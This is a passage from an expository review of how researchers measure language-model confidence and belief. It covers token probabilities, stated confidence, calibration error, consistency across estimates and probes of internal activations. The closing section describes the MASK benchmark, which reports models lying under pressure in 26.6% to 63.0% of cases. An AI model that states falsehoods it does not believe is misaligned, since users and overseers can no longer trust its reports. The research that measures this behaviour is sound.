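An evaluator who measures the probability after a single chain of reasoning will get 0.99 for B or 0.99 for C instead of this figure, depending on which chain the model happened to write. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", a high probability for "B" mostly shows that the model can copy its own conclusion.

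The probability of "B" right after the question, before any reasoning, is a third quantity. It shows how the model would answer if it had to answer immediately, and it might be only 0.30. That would be a fair measure of what the model can recall without working anything out, but a poor guide to the answer it would give a user. The evaluator can estimate the overall figure of 0.596 without access to probabilities by asking the question many times and counting the answers. Calibration concerns whether that figure matches the model's chance of being right.

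Asking a model to reason can also change its score in ways unrelated to reasoning. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* compared prompts with no solved examples, prompts with four, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, on a task of identifying the technique behind a cyberattack. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by up to 40 points, with a median of 7 points over ten models. The scoring program read only the final answer line, so some of the change may come from where the models put their answers.

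### Tasks without an answer to score

With every probability method, the researcher must supply the strings to be scored. That is easy for a multiple-choice question, but Lyu and colleagues point out that people also ask chatbots for holiday suggestions or stories, and those requests have no fixed set of answers.

The probability a model gives to a sample story is almost useless for judging whether the model can write well, because probability is split among many possible wordings. Suppose the story has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5, which is high for fiction. The probability of the whole story is then about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and an equally good story about a different character might be a billion times more or less likely. A researcher could instead have the model choose between a good story and a bad one, but that would test whether it can recognise a good story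 rather than write one.

For such tasks, a person or a model has to judge the written answers, which introduces errors of its own. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that human judges often prefer longer and more fluent replies even when they contain factual mistakes, and that the order and length of answers can influence model judges.

### Access to log probabilities

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only by their written answers, because the interfaces it used for them didn't return the necessary token log probabilities. It therefore left both models out of its comparison of probability and written scores.

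If an interface returns the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens in the model's own reply, a researcher can use first-token scoring as long as all the answer letters are among them. Cloze scoring and minimal pairs won't work with such an interface, because they require the probability of text that the researcher supplies, however unlikely the model is to write it.

Written answers are available from every model, so they are the obvious choice for comparing open models with commercial ones. A table that scored open models by probability and commercial ones by written answer could be badly misleading. On RedSage-Bench, changing the scoring method alone moved Gemma 4's score by 40.9 points.

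## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

To estimate how likely a chatbot's answer to a factual question is to be right, an evaluator can ask the model, which will usually state a percentage, or calculate a probability from its token probabilities. The evaluator can easily check either number over many questions by counting how many answers were right.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. If it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those answers. The same model could be perfectly calibrated at 60% confidence, with 60 of 100 answers right.

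Expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. Papers use different bins, and some describe squaring the gaps, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

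A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the grammar tests. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

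### Four measures of confidence

Suppose a model says that Thomas Jefferson was the third president of the United States. The table shows four ways to measure its confidence, with invented values.

| Measure | What the evaluator does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording | Reads the probability of "Thomas Jefferson" after the question | 0.55 |
| P(True) | Shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" | 0.92 |
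| Agreement among samples | Asks ten times and counts the answers that mean the same | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a percentage and reads the reply | 0.95 |

The first value is low because the model also gives 0.30 to plain "Jefferson", which is equally correct. The wording of a false claim can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word is likely given the words before it.

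The tokens that state a model's confidence also have probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." to calculate an average, weighting the midpoint of each digit's range by that digit's probability. If "9" has a probability of 0.6, "8" has 0.3 and "5" has 0.1, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.88, although the most likely written answer would begin with 0.9.

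### Calibration before and after tuning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration usually improved with model size, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved it further. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model was biased against choosing.

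P(True) was harder to calibrate. Without solved examples, it was usually close to 50% whatever the model had answered, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. The models also judged an answer more accurately after seeing five of their own sampled answers to the same question, though this helped less with long answers such as computer programs.

Tuning can worsen this calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probabilities of the option letters against accuracy on part of MMLU. The base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but it became significantly less so after further training.

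If "B" is the right continuation 70% of the time, next-token prediction scores a model highest when it assigns "B" a probability of 0.70, whereas reinforcement learning that rewards right answers scores it highest when it always writes "B". Kadavath and colleagues saw the same miscalibration in their own tuned models and largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution. At that setting, an option with a probability of 0.97 against three others at 0.01 each falls to about 0.68. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top choice doesn't change.

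Base models don't seem to need to be large to be well calibrated, at least when answers are grouped by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration in base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. It also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version with further training on human preferences was not.

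A tuned model can still be better calibrated than an older one. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical exam questions where its chosen option had an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the questions where it gave a similar probability.

### Why two studies of stated confidence disagree

Stated confidence began as a skill that researchers trained into a model. OpenAI's *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* describes a GPT-3 model that learned to attach phrases such as "90% confidence" to its answers to mathematics problems. Tian and colleagues asked whether chat models could do this without special training, and concluded that their stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities. Xiong and colleagues concluded that stated confidence was far too high. These are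 some of the ECEs from the first study:

| Model and test | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, with one guess | Stated, with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
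| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

The first column shows what Tian and colleagues call the model's conditional probability. They couldn't access token probabilities for the commercial models, so they estimated the conditional probability from ten samples grouped by meaning. The study therefore doesn't show that stated confidence beats token probabilities. For Claude, they also used a default setting that samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. A one-token answer with a probability of 75% would then come up every time, and its estimated probability would be 100%.

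On SciQ, stated confidence with a single guess was only slightly better than agreement for GPT-4, and worse for Claude 1. Most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each. The researchers compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, mostly on tasks that needed reasoning or professional knowledge. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, the models nearly always stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, but were right much less often. A model that does this can look well calibrated on an easy test. If it always states 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02 when it gets 88% of the answers right and 0.40 when it gets half right.

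The two results are compatible because stated confidence can be better than another measure without being good enough. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence did better than agreement but was still badly wrong.

Xiong and colleagues also compared methods that use token probabilities with methods that don't. They call the gap narrow and give the example of an AUROC of 0.605 with token probabilities and 0.522 without. Chance is 0.5, so in that example the confidence scores obtained without token probabilities were almost no help in finding errors, and token probabilities helped a little.

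Some other comparisons favor stated confidence, and others favor token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and finds that which does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

### Newer models and models that reason

Newer models seem to state their confidence more accurately, though the evidence is uneven. Han (2025) reports in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) cites work by Yoon and colleagues that also found better calibration in models trained to reason.

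*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration. It measures how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, rather than the confidence the model states. Its theory predicts good calibration only if the model already has that distribution when it starts to write. A model that has to work out the answer doesn't have the distribution yet, but it may be able to state a sensible percentage once it has finished.

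*CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a model states before reasoning from the confidence it states after answering. The first should be the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second the chance that the answer it gave is right. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem go smoothly and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% run into difficulties and are right 15% of the time. The stated confidence should be 60% beforehand and either 90% or 15% afterwards, depending on how the attempt went. An evaluator who scored both numbers against the same target would wrongly penalize one of them.

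Stated confidence after reasoning still has large errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one, and averaged the confidence stated with it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6% on the kinds of question later used for training and 30.5% on other kinds. Training aimed at improving stated confidence cut these errors to 9.7% and 18.2%.

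Evaluators can remove most of this error without retraining the model if they have questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found ECEs of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for a measure that the researchers had already calibrated. The researchers then fitted a curve that replaces each stated value with the model's accuracy at that value on separate questions. This reduced the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032.

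The curve never reverses the order of two confidence values, so it couldn't improve discrimination, and stated confidence remained worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), a correction of this kind reduced GPT-5-mini's ECE on one emotion-rating scale from 0.624 to 0.005. An evaluator could get a similar ECE by ignoring the model's stated confidence and assigning its average accuracy to every answer.

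### Distributions of opinion

A model can be right or wrong about how many people hold each view on a survey question, even if the question itself has no right answer, such as whether the government should raise taxes. To get the model's estimate, evaluators can read the probabilities it assigns to the options, collect simulated answers, or ask it to state the percentages.

Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that stated percentages came closest of the three methods to data from real people. They measured distance by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If 60% of people agree with a claim and 40% disagree, a model that gives 80% and 20% is off by 0.20. GPT-4 was off by 0.204 on average when it stated the percentages and by 0.237 when it wrote out a sequence of simulated answers.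 People who guessed the opinions of others were off by 0.250, but Meister and colleagues warn that people are known to be bad at this.

The result makes sense for tuned models. Tuning tends to concentrate probability on one answer, so token probabilities match a divided population poorly. On survey questions, the most probable option letter also often differs from the model's written answer. When the model states percentages instead, it is answering a factual question about the population.

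Matching the overall average is easier than reproducing differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared 164 combinations of model runs and prompting modes with a baseline that gave every demographic group the overall average. The baseline was at least as accurate as 157 of them. The median score was 0.832 for accuracy but only 0.060 for reproducing differences between groups.

A general bias towards certain answers may hide some of those differences. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash simulate 30 groups, and neither predicted the groups' answers better than the national figures did. After the researchers removed each model's average error on each option, the simulated differences between groups correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.83. The sampling favoured a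 wide spread of groups, so these correlations are probably too high for groups in general.

### The law of total probability

Evaluators can also check a model's estimates against each other, without any survey data. If a population consists of groups $z$, the share of people who hold a view $X$ must be

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Suppose a model estimates that half of adults are under 50, that 70% of adults under 50 support a policy, and that 40% of older adults do. These estimates imply that 55% of all adults support it. If the model's direct answer for all adults is 65%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

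Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, applied this test to frontier models. They repeatedly split a population in two to form a tree of smaller and smaller groups. They asked for an estimate for each group, added the estimates together weighted by group size, and compared the totals at different levels of the tree. The models widely violated the law. Totals built from small groups were often closer to human data than the direct estimate, a pattern that Wolf and colleagues call the macro fallacy.

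They infer that models contain information about small groups that they don't use when asked about everyone. This may be right, but adding up many estimates also cancels out random errors, so part of the improvement could occur without that information.

Earlier studies tested simpler rules. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements deviated from probability theory in systematic ways, similar to people's. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) found that models often broke rules such as the requirement that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Newer models follow some rules much better than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never, in English, rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but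 in 29% of cases it broke a rule about how probabilities should change with a dose.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven current models. In one type of item, the model sees reports from several news sources with their track records. Separate prompts ask how likely a claim is to be true, how likely a source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the total in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Some questions came in three wordings, to separate lasting inconsistency from answers that merely vary with the phrasing. These are the results for five of the models:

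| Model | Average gap | Lasting inconsistency | Error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from the wording. Averaging several answers would shrink GLM's gap but not Gemini's. The main comparison has only 90 items, so the figures for lasting inconsistency are imprecise.

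The best two models are nearly consistent, which seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' result. The difference in tasks may explain this. Potash's prompts contain the evidence, whereas estimates about a real population depend on what the model learned in training. Every model was close to consistent on synthetic items that stated all the probabilities. The macro fallacy also did not appear in every model. Where the gap was large, Gemini's total was closer to the truth than its direct answer in 64% of cases, but for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the total had a larger average error than the direct answer.

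In all seven models, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the direct answer is accurate, because GPT-6.1 Sol's answers agreed with each other far better than they agreed with the truth.

Token probabilities after a single prompt can't break this law because they come from one distribution. Stated estimates come from separate prompts, and next-token prediction doesn't force the replies to be consistent.

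### Which measure predicts correct answers

When a base model chooses between lettered options, the option probabilities are the best-supported measure of its confidence. They are less reliable after tuning, and they add little information once a model has written out its reasoning.

Agreement among samples works with any model and takes the reasoning into account, but it takes several times as much computation as a single answer. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. This is probably why agreement did so badly on TruthfulQA, where many questions invite a common misconception.

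Stated confidence takes little compute to obtain, and asking the model for several guesses usually makes it more realistic. If the evaluator has enough questions with known answers to correct the numbers, raw calibration matters little, and the evaluator should choose the measure with the highest AUROC on similar questions. P(True) is most useful for long answers, where two correct samples rarely have the same wording, but the evidence for it comes mainly from base models with solved examples in the prompt.

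### Why calibration doesn't reveal an inner state

A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated despite using no information about each day's weather. Similarly, a model could learn that people get questions about obscure battles wrong more often than questions about capital cities. If it stated lower confidence for the battles, its stated confidence might match its accuracy without depending on whether it had learned the particular fact.

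Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. A predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 when the task was to supply the last words of passages. To find out whether the predictors had only learned which questions are hard, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the general difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to fully explain the predictions.

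The recalibration curve in *Causal Evidence* greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence without changing anything inside the models. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that stated confidence reports an inner state, because an evaluator can produce it by fitting a curve to the model's answers. Poor calibration doesn't rule out a connection to an inner state either. A model's stated confidence might be 95% when an internal signal is strong and 85% when it is weak, and be too high both times.

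Two studies offer more direct evidence about the internal signal, whether or not it counts as a degree of belief. In *Causal Evidence*, stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline to answer, so it was related to their behaviour as well as to the facts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined Llama-3-8B before and after training it to state its confidence accurately. The training mainly refined how the later layers turned internal activity into a confidence value. The paper describes this as consistent with a readout of uncertainty already present in the model. A researcher could test this by changing that activity while keeping the question and answer fixed, as Lindsey did with injected concepts, and checking whether the stated percentage also changes.

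## Which measurements could count as evidence of belief

A calibrated percentage or an output probability could be evidence, though not proof, that a model has a degree of belief. How strong the evidence is depends on what counts as a belief. At a minimum, a belief must be about the world and not just about text, and it must affect what the model does in more than one situation.

### Likely text and true claims

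Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model probably saw "B58" near "BMW" far more often than near "Volvo" in training.

An output probability is primarily an estimate of how likely a piece of text is to come next. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular mistake and 30% give the true answer. A perfect predictor with no other information about the text would assign the mistake a probability of 0.70, even if it had an internal way to identify the true answer.

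Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that being trained to predict text doesn't rule out having beliefs. Some sceptics conclude that it does, and the paper quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Tracking the truth could also help a text predictor, for instance when it has to continue both a physics textbook and a forum post that gets the physics wrong.

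The reply defeats the argument that prediction rules out belief, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this. They say it probably won't be useful to describe models as believers if they turn out to have nothing that works like a belief.

### Degrees of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean that the models literally have them. Several of these researchers have written that a model that imitated a well-calibrated person could still be dishonest about its own confidence, which makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own. If the researchers only wanted calibrated numbers, such a model would be good enough.

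Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, or internal degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A model that can navigate a simulated space with commands like "move left" and then describe the layout might have credences about where things are, or it might be relying on statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but they could do this even if the activations represented something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

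Even if credences exist, the usual methods may not measure them. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and finds these invented probabilities for the next token: 0.50 for "Yes", 0.20 for equivalents such as "yes" and "sure", 0.10 for "No", 0.12 for "probably" and 0.08 for irrelevant tokens. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

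| Rule | Credence that Fincher directed it |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Add the equivalents of "Yes" | 0.70 |
| Divide that sum by the total for "Yes", "No" and their equivalents | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 |

The first rule omits other ways of saying yes. The second counts irrelevant tokens as evidence against the claim. The third omits "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. It isn't obvious how to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 70% chance of saying yes. The numbers also change if the researcher words the question differently.

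Repeated sampling has a similar problem, because temperature and other sampling settings affect how often each answer appears. Researchers can avoid this by drawing from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, but Keeling and Street point out that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match a credence.

These objections are strongest against exact figures. If a model favoured Fincher over every other director under all three rules and many wordings, uncertainty about whether its credence was 0.70 or 0.875 would be a weak reason to dismiss the preference. But the preference might still be about text, as it was in the bus example.

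### Four standards for a belief

An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one would win them a dollar. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may have no preference for money. But researchers can read and change every number inside an open model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a pattern of activations that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

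To count as a belief, a representation should be accurate about claims the model has had every chance to learn, such as "Paris is the capital of France", because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable list of facts. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently found something other than truth.

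**Coherence.** A measurement of belief should assign the same value to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite value to the negation of either. A researcher can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't represent both "even" and "odd" as true. Potash's test of the law of total probability applied the same standard to stated estimates. Coherence alone is too weak to establish belief, since the claims that are true in a consistent fictional world are also coherent.

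Uniformity requires that the same pattern represent truth whether the sentence is about cities or the sizes of numbers. Without it, a probe trained on settled facts can't show what a model believes about an open question, which is often what researchers want to know. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern differed even between plain and negated sentences about cities, which is weak evidence against a single representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard. A model could track the truth piecemeal, but researchers would then have trouble finding its beliefs.

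**Use.** The model should use the representation when it chooses its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

Many theories of belief require no such representation. People explained each other's actions by beliefs and desires long before anyone could look inside a brain, and some theories hold that a belief is just a consistent pattern of behaviour. Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend prompting in a similar spirit in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. They treat language models as a new kind of organism and prompting as behavioural science, which they consider no less scientific than studying the models' internals.

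That is a good defence of experiments with prompts, but it doesn't make any single answer good evidence of belief. Behavioural scientists vary the conditions until only a few explanations are left, rather than assuming that an animal's first response shows what it believes.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman and colleagues compared what a model's outputs and its internal activations reveal about the same facts. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring an answer with information from the model. Then

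$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

$K_q$ is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that reads its internal activations gets a clearly higher average $K_q$ than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

These are the scores for the Volvo question, including P(True), which comes from asking the model to check each answer.

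| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

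The probe ranks every pair correctly, but its scores would make poor estimates of the model's degrees of belief. Even the highest score is below 0.5, which would mean that the model thought each answer was probably wrong.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer if it wasn't among the samples, which happened for 64% of questions. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

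The probe beat every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average score was 40% higher than the best output-based method's, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the output-based methods had no such training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based method, and the study tried only three. P(True) was the best of them in every case and accounted for much of Llama's small gap, so a better question might close some of the rest. The probe could also have learned regularities that help it guess, such as that a product's name often includes its maker's name. These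 problems probably don't explain the whole gap, but 40% isn't a precise measure of these models' hidden knowledge, and models with more than 9 billion parameters may have more or less of it.

### A direction for grammar

Researchers have also looked inside models for grammatical knowledge, where string probability mixes grammar with how likely the message is. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used an especially simple probe on 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

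$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if the model's activations $x$ for it, after centring, point in the same general direction as $\theta$, meaning $\theta^{\top}x > 0$. A probe this simple can learn little grammar by itself, so its correct classifications probably reflect distinctions the model already makes.

The researchers fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 constructions in BLiMP. It detected grammaticality in 13% of them for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. Probes fitted to one construction often worked on others, which is some evidence of uniformity.

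To separate grammaticality from probability, the researchers fitted new probes to a sample whose grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and whose ungrammatical ones came from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected only probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have done badly on ordinary test sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose.

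The researchers also checked other properties that make a sentence sound good or bad, including plausibility and truth. Grammar probes transferred to these properties in about 11% of cases, so the directions overlap a little. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from $\theta$, the probes worked about as well as before. The probes stopped working when they removed the part that $\theta$ shared with other grammar probes, which shows that the removal method was strong enough to disable them.

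This is good evidence that the larger models have a separate representation of grammaticality, but the probes weren't very accurate. In the five models with the clearest signals, the successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead compared the two sentences in each BLiMP pair, the probe did much worse than string probability in small models but up to 6.9 points better in large ones. Each method did better on some constructions, so neither can replace the other.

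### Information a model doesn't use

A probe can detect information anywhere in the activations, even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Similarly, a tree's rings carry information about past droughts but don't affect when the tree drops its leaves.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on Harding's work on what makes a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in the right way, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only that the pattern carries the information.

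Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations. A model normally predicts "are" after "People". If changing its representation of "People" from plural to singular makes "is" more likely, the model was using that representation to choose the verb. Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test for truth. They asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, shifted the activations along the supposed truth direction, and measured the effect on the probabilities of "True" and "False". A shift can also disrupt the model generally, so researchers should compare its effect with the effects of random shifts of the same size.

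Even a clear result shows only that the model uses the measured information in one task. Verb agreement is easy to test because a plural subject should take a plural verb. Beliefs are harder to test because they can affect almost anything the model does, and their effect depends on what else it is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive someone about the weather needs accurate beliefs about it as much as an honest model does.

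Hidden knowledge is therefore awkward evidence of belief. When a model never gives the right answer in 1,000 attempts, the information found by the probe has almost no influence on how the model answers that question. Gekhman and colleagues' definition counts such a case as perfect knowledge, while Herrmann and Levinstein's standard would count it as a belief only if the information affected some other task. Some of the information does, since P(True) often brought out knowledge that the written answers missed. The grammar study leaves the question of what causes a sentence to fall on one side of the boundary or the other to future work.

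### Beliefs under pressure

Behavioural tests start from what models do, so it is less difficult to show that a model uses what they measure. The difficulty is in finding out which of a model's answers, if any, expresses what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer a model gives when it has no reason to lie as its belief, provided that the answer is consistent, and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure.

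Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing publicity for someone. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times. If the claim has only two possible values, the researchers also ask the model two indirect questions. A second language model works out which value each reply states or implies. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the claim and don't count anything it states under pressure as a lie.

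The researchers report lying rates from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2 in their main list of ten models, all released by early 2025. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to have lower honesty scores. The scoring may explain part of this trend, because larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose two models each lie in half the cases where they have a consistent belief. If one has consistent beliefs on 50% of the claims and the other on 90%, their lying rates will be 25% and 45%.

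MASK's measure of belief is a prompted answer, with the weaknesses that prompted answers have in tests of grammar. Asking the same question three times catches random variation but not a steady bias. A model that knows nothing about a claim but answers "yes" 90% of the time whatever the question will give the same answer all three times in 73% of cases (0.9³ + 0.1³). The indirect questions could expose this bias only if "no" is the consistent answer to some of them, and MASK has none for numerical claims.

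The answer to a neutral prompt is better evidence of belief if the researcher also asks about the negation of the claim, swaps the order of any options, and checks that the model understands the question by including facts it certainly knows. For open models, the researcher can compare the answers with P(True) or a probe. A task that depends on the fact without asking about it would also help. Ren and colleagues describe this kind of evidence when they explain what they mean by belief. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital.

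The pressure prompt needs checks too, because it might change the model's belief instead of tempting it to lie. Ren and colleagues therefore left out prompts that claimed to present new evidence. They also left out obvious role-play, since a false line in a story isn't a lie. They tried to build an intention to mislead into the situations rather than test for it in each reply. One of MASK's six categories puts the relevant facts in the prompt and, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), has no neutral questions for that reason. In that category, the test assumes that the model believes what it has just read.

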